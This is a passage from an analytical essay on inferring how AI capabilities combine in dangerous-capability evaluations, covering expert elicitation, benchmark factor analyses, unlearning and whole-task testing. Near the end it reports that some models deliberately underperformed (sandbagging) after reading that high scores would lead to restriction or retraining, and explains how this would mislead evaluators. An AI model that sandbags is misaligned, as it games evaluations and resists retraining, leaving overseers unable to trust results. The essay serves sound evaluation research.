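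The relevant knowledge is also split between professions. To say whether lacking a skill rules out the harm, someone needs to know both which laboratory steps usually go wrong, as a virologist does, and what a model can do with the right tools, as an evaluator does. In a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, most of the biology and biosecurity experts thought that AI models wouldn't match a leading team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030. Tests suggested that a model had already done so by April 2025.

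Experts may also refuse to describe a route because the description would be dangerous. Assessors can instead ask whether lacking a particular skill would stop someone, which an expert can answer without explaining why. The assessor then has to take the answer on trust. A complete set of answers could also be as sensitive as a list of the routes, because it determines the dependency structure.

Much expert work on AI risk starts from a structure somebody else supplied. The experts consulted for Google DeepMind's cyberattack framework estimated what each stage of an attack had cost in past cases. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 skilled forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if an AI model could match the virologists on the test. Such estimates help in deciding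 how seriously to take a capability, but the organisers chose the capability and the respondents only estimated a probability. An expert who thought a different combination of skills mattered more could express that only indirectly, by giving a lower number.

### Asking "how else?" first

One remedy is to have experts look for routes before they estimate anything and before they see anyone else's diagram. The assessor asks for one way to reach the target, then takes something away and asks how else a system could do it. To choose what to take away, the assessor picks a smallest set of capabilities that breaks every route found so far. For the technical project, the conversation with a perfect expert might go as follows:

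| The system lacks | How could it still complete the project? | What the assessor learns |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | plan, code and do research | route {P, C, R} |
| planning | it couldn't | blocking set {P} |
| coding | plan and recruit people | route {P, H} |
| coding, recruiting | plan, do research and use specialist software | route {P, S, R} |
| research, recruiting | it couldn't | blocking set {H, R} |
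| coding, recruiting, software | it couldn't | blocking set {H, C, S} |

Each question produces either a new route or a new blocking set, as long as the expert leaves out unnecessary capabilities. The questioning is complete when every set that would break all the known routes has been tested. Six questions are enough here, although there are 32 profiles and thousands of possible rules.

The method is impractical for large thresholds because each route and each blocking set needs its own question, and "at least 10 of 20" has 184,756 routes and 167,960 blocking sets. The assessor therefore also has to ask whether particular skills matter or only how many of them a system has. The other weakness is that an expert who answers "it couldn't" may only have failed to think of a way. Half of the answers in the table are of this kind, and they are the ones a safety argument depends on.

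Comparing the routes found by separate teams can show roughly how many are still missing. Ecologists similarly estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose one team finds 12 routes and another finds 10, with 6 in common. The second team found half of the first team's routes. If it also found half of all the routes, there are 20 in total. The teams found 16 different routes between them, so about four are still missing.

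This estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that every route is equally easy to find. In practice, both teams will find the well-known routes. If that raised the overlap to 8, the estimate would be 15 routes in total, with only one missed by both teams. The method will therefore usually underestimate the total, and it can't count a route that neither team could have recognised. Teams with different backgrounds, such as one of virologists and one of model evaluators, are less likely to miss the same routes.

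### Allowing for routes nobody has found

A modeller can also add a branch for unlisted routes, as Barrett and Baum did with their "other" nodes. The car diagrams had such a branch too, and people gave it about a third of the weight it should have had. Tripling an expert's figure wouldn't be a sound correction, because nothing suggests that the error is the same size for AI threats. The branch is more useful if the assessor ties its weight to evidence, such as the estimate from separate teams or the number of routes found in the past year.

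Asking experts for wider ranges is no substitute for stating the dependencies, because people tend to give ranges that are too narrow. When people give a range that they are 98% sure contains the true value, the value lies outside it 20% to 50% of the time, according to Slovic and colleagues. In one study, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation gave way. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, and none of the ranges did.

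Nuclear engineers have worked on this problem for decades. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 used fault trees to estimate the chance that a reactor core would melt. A committee that reviewed it in 1978 was certain that the study had understated its margins of error, but couldn't say by how much. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance now treats "completeness uncertainty" separately from uncertainty about the numbers or the model. Completeness uncertainty covers causes that analysts know about but have left out, and causes that nobody has thought of. Analysts can often put an upper limit on the effect of known omissions by making pessimistic assumptions. For unknown ones, regulators rely on safety margins and several layers of protection, which can work even if the list of causes is incomplete.

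However, experts can also misjudge how layers of protection depend on one another. In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the material around some electrical cables. The reactor had several emergency cooling systems so that one could take over if another failed, but their cables ran close together and the fire disabled all the systems. An analyst who had assumed that the systems could only fail separately would have thought that losing them all would take several unlikely events.

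## Why can tests on AI systems not easily reveal the structure?

If experts can't state the dependencies reliably, evaluators may not be able to infer them from test results either. They would have to test AI systems with different capabilities, see which ones manage the target task, and keep whichever rule fits, but the systems needed to tell the possible rules apart may not exist.

Suppose only two capabilities, A and B, bear on a target. Evaluators test a system with neither, a system with only A and a system with both, and only the last succeeds. These results fit two of the six monotone rules, "A and B" and "B alone". Testing more systems of these three kinds, or testing them more accurately, won't show which rule is correct. The evaluators need a system that has B without A, which would fail under "A and B" and succeed under "B alone". Statisticians call this an identification problem,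 because different explanations predict the same data.

The problem grows quickly with more capabilities. Suppose every developer's systems acquire planning, research, recruiting, coding and specialist software in that order, so only six profiles can be tested. Suppose also that systems can complete the technical project once they have recruiting, but not before. Of the 7,581 monotone rules for five capabilities, 3,565 fit these results. One of them requires planning, research and recruiting together, and another requires only recruiting. The results determine the outcome for only 8 of the 32 possible profiles: the four that include planning, research and recruiting, and the four that include nothing beyond planning and research.

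All 3,565 rules make the same predictions for systems that follow the usual order. Their predictions differ only for systems that depart from it, such as one that a developer has trained not to do research.

### Do model abilities rise together?

*AI Cartography* (2026) describes two extremes. In the first, which it calls the naive assumption of many leaderboards, each benchmark (a standard test for AI models) measures a separate ability, uncorrelated with the rest. In the second, a single general ability accounts for everything the scores have in common.

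Most recent results are closer to the second. Researchers usually look for the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation between models. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2025) reports that this sum captured 76% of the variation among 4,576 models on six benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90%, though for only 19 models on five benchmarks.

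Other choices of tests give lower figures. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* puts the share at about half, using data from an index that combines 39 benchmarks. *CogBattery* (2026) tested 54 models on basic cognitive tasks like those psychologists give people, and found a share of 39%. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), an early analysis of 29 models on 27 tasks, needed three factors to explain the results.

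These percentages aren't strictly comparable. Most come from principal component analysis. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that this method treats all variation as shared and makes no allowance for measurement error. The 75% comes from factor analysis, which does allow for it. The choice of benchmarks also affects the percentages, because scores on tests of much the same thing will be correlated.

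Strong correlation makes the decisive profiles rare. If five benchmarks are all equally correlated with one another, a 90% share corresponds to a correlation of about 0.88 between any two. If two yes-or-no capabilities, A and B, were that strongly correlated and half of all models had each, only about 3% of models would have B without A, so a sample of 19 would probably contain none. In the earlier example of five strongly correlated capabilities, only about one system in 2,000 would have planning and recruiting but none of the other three, compared with one in 200 if the capabilities were independent.

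A correlation between two abilities doesn't show that one depends on the other, because both may depend on something else. In *CogBattery*, the main dimension correlated at about 0.8 with the logarithm of the models' size, so much of the pattern may mean only that larger models do better at most things. Epoch AI distinguishes two explanations for the general dimension, which would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" one, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. In the "contingent" one, the abilities are separate and developers work on all of them because customers want them all.

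The two explanations differ in what developers could build. If the abilities are separate, a developer could build a system that has B without A, and evaluators could test it. There is a little evidence for this. Epoch AI found a second, much weaker dimension on which Anthropic's Claude models scored high. Models that scored high on it tended to do better on tasks that require acting over many steps and worse on vision and advanced mathematics. But this dimension was only borderline statistically significant.

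### Inferring a hierarchy from a leaderboard

Jin and colleagues tried to identify causes, not just correlations, using the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models. Many entries are variants of the same few base models, made by fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on narrower data. Comparing variants of one base model removes some of the effect of size and original training, since the variants share both.

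They identified the base model for 3,360 of the 4,576 entries. They assume that the six benchmark scores are weighted sums of three hidden abilities, with the same weights for every base model. They also assume that the abilities form a hierarchy in which each is a weighted sum of those before it, plus its own independent contribution. The strength of each link may differ between base models, and these differences help to reveal the order of the abilities.

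Jin and colleagues' analysis of four base models produced a chain from general problem-solving to following instructions to advanced mathematics. They had started with the eight most common base models, kept five whose scores varied in similar ways, and then dropped the one that fitted the shared hierarchy less well. When they repeated the analysis with six base models, the ability at the top of the chain became a trade-off between general reasoning and following instructions. They concluded that the link from following instructions to mathematics was the more robust of the two.

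They also tested that link by fine-tuning models on about 500 examples from the instruction-following benchmark.

| Base model | Instruction-following score | Advanced mathematics score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12% → 50% | 5% → 5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16% → 63% | 13% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33% → 50% | 23% → 28% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36% → 55% | 29% → 32% |

Mathematics scores improved in the two Qwen models but not in the other two. This partly agrees with the hierarchy, in which the link is about twice as strong for Qwen models as for Llama models. (Gemma was not among the four models tested.) Jin and colleagues warn that a better mathematics score may come from giving answers in the required format, without any improvement in mathematical reasoning.

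Even an accurate hierarchy of this kind wouldn't show whether a dependency is "all", "any" or "at least k". In a weighted sum, one more point of instruction-following adds the same amount to mathematics whatever else the model can do, but under an "all" rule it would add nothing if the model lacked another prerequisite. A link from A to B means that improving A tends to improve B, which could be true even if many models can do B without A.

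### How many tests would settle the structure?

Suppose evaluators could build a system with any profile they liked and that every test gave the right answer. They would still have to test every smallest succeeding profile and every largest failing one. The smallest succeeding profiles are the routes. A largest failing profile contains everything except one blocking set, so adding any missing capability makes it succeed. For the technical project there are six:

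| Profile | Result |
|---|---|
| P, H | succeeds |
| P, C, R | succeeds |
| P, S, R | succeeds |
| C, R, H, S | fails |
| P, C, S | fails |
| P, R | fails |

These six results determine the outcomes for all 32 profiles, because adding capabilities to a profile that succeeds never makes it fail, and removing capabilities from one that fails never makes it succeed. All six are needed. If the evaluators skipped {P, H}, the results for the other 31 profiles would also fit a rule under which planning and recruiting are not enough on their own but are enough with any third capability.

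| Rule | Smallest succeeding profiles | Largest failing profiles | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of five | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Any of five | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| At least 3 of 5 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Any complete pair out of ten pairs | 10 | 1,024 | 1,034 |
| At least 10 of 20 | 184,756 | 167,960 | 352,716 |

If evaluators already know that the prerequisites are interchangeable, they can confirm a threshold of "at least 10 of 20" with two tests, by showing that a system with ten prerequisites succeeds and a system with nine fails. But they need separate evidence that the prerequisites are interchangeable, because that is also a claim about the structure.

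The table gives the number of tests needed by evaluators who have already guessed the right rule and only want to confirm it. Finding the rule usually takes more tests. In 1988 the computer scientist Dana Angluin described an efficient procedure in which the learner can ask two kinds of question. The learner can ask whether a given profile succeeds, or propose a complete rule to a teacher, who either confirms it or supplies a profile for which the rule is wrong. The procedure starts with the rule "nothing succeeds". Whenever the teacher supplies a succeeding profile that the current rule misses, the learner removes capabilities from that profile one at a time, restoring any that are needed, until only a route is left. The learner then adds that route to the rule and proposes the rule again.

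For m routes and n capabilities, this takes at most m × n tests and m + 1 proposals, or 15 tests and four proposals for the technical project. Angluin also proved that a learner who can't make proposals may need exponentially many tests, even for a short rule. With the ten pairs, for example, there are only ten routes, but the learner has to check that none of the 1,024 ways to select one capability from each pair is also enough. With twenty pairs, there would be more than a million selections to check.

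For a dangerous capability, nobody can act as the teacher who confirms a proposed rule or supplies a counterexample. The nearest equivalent to a counterexample is an incident in which a system does something that should be impossible under the rule. A learner can instead check the rule on randomly chosen systems, but then the rule is only likely to be right about systems like those in the sample. If the capabilities in the sample always rise together, the learner has the same identification problem as before.

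Later work has made such tests easier to plan. In 1996, Fredman and Khachiyan found a fairly fast way to check whether a list of routes and a list of blocking sets are complete and, if they aren't, to find a profile that neither list settles. A computer can therefore choose the next test, but someone still has to run it. Real tests also give wrong results. If each test independently has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 tests for "at least 3 of 5" are right is only 36%.

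### Separating "all" from "any" in noisy data

Psychologists who design school tests have statistical models for this problem. DINA is short for "deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate", and DINO is the same with "or". Both start from a list of the skills that bear on each test question. They allow for slips, in which a student who has the necessary skills answers wrongly, and for guesses, in which a student without them answers correctly. If s is the chance of a slip and g the chance of a correct guess, the chance of a correct answer is:

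- DINA: 1 − s if the student has all the listed skills, otherwise g
- DINO: 1 − s if the student has at least one of the listed skills, otherwise g

For a question with two listed skills, a 10% chance of a slip and a 20% chance of a correct guess, the predictions are:

| Student has | DINA | DINO |
|---|---|---|
| neither skill | 20% | 20% |
| A only | 20% | 90% |
| B only | 20% | 90% |
| both skills | 90% | 90% |

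The two models' predictions differ only for students with exactly one skill. Suppose half of the students have each skill and the correlation between the skills is 0.9. Then only 5% have exactly one skill, and the predicted share of correct answers is 53% under DINA and 57% under DINO. In a sample of 54, the predictions differ by about two correct answers.

The models also need suitable questions. Gu and Xu proved in 2019 that estimating a DINA model without restricting the mix of profiles requires, for each skill, at least one question that tests it alone and at least three that involve it. They assumed that every combination of skills occurs among the students. Experts usually list the skills each question needs, and if the list is incomplete, a statistician may find that the wrong rule fits the data well. De la Torre's more general G-DINA model can represent "all", "any" and threshold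 rules by giving each combination of skills its own success rate, but a question with five skills then requires 32 rates.

Applying these models to AI systems would raise further problems. Leaderboards include thousands of AI models, but many are close relatives, so they provide less information than the same number of students would. For example, the 54 AI models in *CogBattery* came from 23 families. The leaderboard analyses above use components, factors or weighted sums, and none of them compares an "all" rule with an "any" rule. For a dangerous target, the most informative test item is the harmful task itself, which evaluators usually can't set.

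### What records of successful tasks can show

Developers also keep records of what AI agents do, and these might show which capabilities agents use together. Spera analysed 900 such records, called trajectories, from ToolBench and TaskBench, two public collections of tasks that involve several software tools. He found at least one conjunctive dependency in 42.6% of the trajectories (95% confidence interval 39.4% to 45.8%). The rate was 47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench.

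For ToolBench, Spera found the dependencies with an automatic mining rule. It marks a set of capabilities as a joint prerequisite for a result if the whole set appears in the trajectory and no chain of single-prerequisite rules leads to the result. Suppose an agent checks the weather and the user's calendar before booking a picnic. If no known rule leads from either check alone to a booking, the mining rule can mark the pair as a joint prerequisite. But the agent may have checked the weather out of habit and needed only the calendar.

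Two people checked a sample of 50 ToolBench trajectories by hand. Their agreement was 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. If they used each label about half the time, they agreed on roughly 45 of the 50. This shows that two people can apply the label consistently, but both could still mistake a habit for a requirement. The TaskBench labels don't depend on the mining rule, because Spera used the human-verified dependency labels that came with the collection.

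The headline figure counts trajectories that contain at least one conjunctive dependency, so the share of dependencies that are conjunctive could be much lower. If every trajectory had five dependencies and each had an independent 10.5% chance of being conjunctive, about 42.6% of trajectories would contain at least one. The confidence interval also covers only sampling uncertainty, not mistakes in the mining rule or differences between these multi-tool tasks and other kinds of work.

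Spera acknowledges that the mining rule could systematically count too many or too few dependencies, and that one team processed both collections. He plans to repeat the study on two other collections, AgentBench and Gorilla, and lists the results as pending. AgentBench would be a better check because some of its tasks include formal descriptions of what each action requires. The source of the existing figures is also unclear, because Spera's second preprint gives the same 42.6%, with the same interval, for sessions from a telecommunications deployment with 12 capabilities, which doesn't match the two public collections.

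Even if every label were correct, a successful run would show only that the capabilities the agent used were enough together, not that each was necessary or that no other set would have worked. In the project example, a success by a system with all five capabilities eliminates just one of the 7,581 monotone rules, the rule that no system succeeds. A success by a system with only planning, coding and research eliminates 2,008. The remaining 5,573 include rules under which coding is unnecessary and rules under which combinations that nobody has seen succeed would also work. The rule that every system succeeds fits any number of successful runs.

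Failures are therefore essential, but ordinary records of them are hard to interpret because the agent may have had everything it needed and made a mistake. Records of tool use also leave out abilities inside the AI model, such as planning, so a set of tools that looks sufficient may depend on an unrecorded ability. The abstract of the Spera preprint claims a bound on how many trajectories are enough to learn the rules, but its closing section lists the question as open. The bound grows with n^(2k), for n capabilities and at most k prerequisites per rule. For 20 capabilities and three prerequisites, n^(2k) is 64 million.

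### Removing a capability

Evaluators can create missing profiles by removing a capability from a system. If a system has both A and B, removing A shows whether B alone is enough. This would solve the identification problem if evaluators could remove one capability completely and leave everything else unchanged.

Tools come closest to this ideal because evaluators control access to them. Even so, a system that loses a program may write a replacement, as happened with the intermediate capability "produces working software" in the project example. The replacement is useful evidence about routes, but only if evaluators notice it. If they record only that the system succeeded without the program, they may conclude that the task never needed what the program did.

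Removing an ability from inside a model, known as unlearning, is much harder. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, it has "so far remained elusive technically" and may damage useful abilities too much to be practical. Researchers have repeatedly recovered supposedly unlearned knowledge with a little further training. A model that refuses to use an ability may still have it.

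Fine-tuning can change several abilities at once. Jin and colleagues compared the original Qwen2.5-14B with versions trained to follow instructions. The average instruction-following score rose from 36% to 82%, and the advanced mathematics score rose from 29% to 55%. But the score on graduate-level science questions fell from 40% to 32%, and the score on a broad knowledge test fell from 53% to 49%. Jin and colleagues also report that training on mathematics often harms other abilities, and they describe improving mathematical reasoning alone as an open problem.

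An unclean removal can mislead evaluators in either direction:

- If coding (C) survives the removal in a system with planning, coding and research, the system still completes the project. The evaluators wrongly conclude that planning and research are enough.
- If the removal also damages research in a system with planning, coding, research and specialist software, the system fails. The evaluators wrongly conclude that coding was necessary, although {P, S, R} is a route.

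Evaluators should therefore retest every listed capability after a removal, including the one they meant to remove. They also have to remove capabilities in combination, because removing one at a time, like asking experts about single failures, reveals only the shared core.

### Failed tests

A failed test shows that the system didn't succeed under the conditions the evaluators chose. Better instructions, more attempts or different tools might have changed the result. Researchers use the term elicitation for the work of getting a model to show its full ability. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* argues that a developer's failure to cause harm with a model doesn't show that outsiders would fail too, because they may put in far more effort. To compensate, it proposes giving testers extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards. It also recommends separating the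 testers from the team that built the safeguards, so that the two groups don't share blind spots.

False failures are especially harmful when evaluators use them to infer a structure. Suppose a system with every capability except recruiting fails the project because its instructions were poor. In a monotone model, a system with fewer capabilities can't do better, so the evaluators infer that recruiting is necessary and that all 16 profiles without it fail. Three of those 16 can in fact complete the project, but the evaluators wrongly judge them safe because of one bad test.

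Repeating a test corrects for bad luck, but not for weak instructions used in every run or for a model that underperforms on purpose, known as sandbagging. In 2025, researchers found that some leading models deliberately gave wrong answers after reading that a high score would lead developers to restrict or retrain them. If a model did this only on dangerous tasks, its results would look just like those of a model that lacked a prerequisite. Evaluators can train the model to do well on the task and see whether its score jumps, but a small improvement could mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the training was ineffective.

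Test results can also go out of date without any change to the model, because developers keep improving the software and tools around it. If a later tool supplies a missing prerequisite, the profile grows even though the structure may stay the same.

### Testing the whole task

Evaluators can avoid much of this difficulty by giving the system the whole task, or the closest safe imitation of it. If the system succeeds, they know its capabilities are sufficient, whether the prerequisites are conjunctive, disjunctive or threshold. They don't need a list of prerequisites, and they can also catch cases where a system has the skills but fails to combine them, which separate tests would miss.

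However, a whole-task test gives a later warning. With the arrival dates used earlier, the system first passes such a test in year 4, when it already has the dangerous capability. Tests of planning and research would have shown progress in years 2 and 3, but evaluators would have needed some idea of how the prerequisites combine to interpret it.

Whole-task tests also require more resources, because each run is long and it takes many runs to show convincingly that a system fails. If a system fails ten independent runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 failures in a row, and the result applies only to the conditions of the test.

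A failure is also evidence only about the routes that the test allows. Evaluators can easily give a system a computer, programming tools and documents to research. They are much less likely to let it hire real strangers, so tests usually exclude the route through planning and recruiting. A system that can plan and recruit but can't do research would fail every run of such a test, but could still complete the project once it had access to people.
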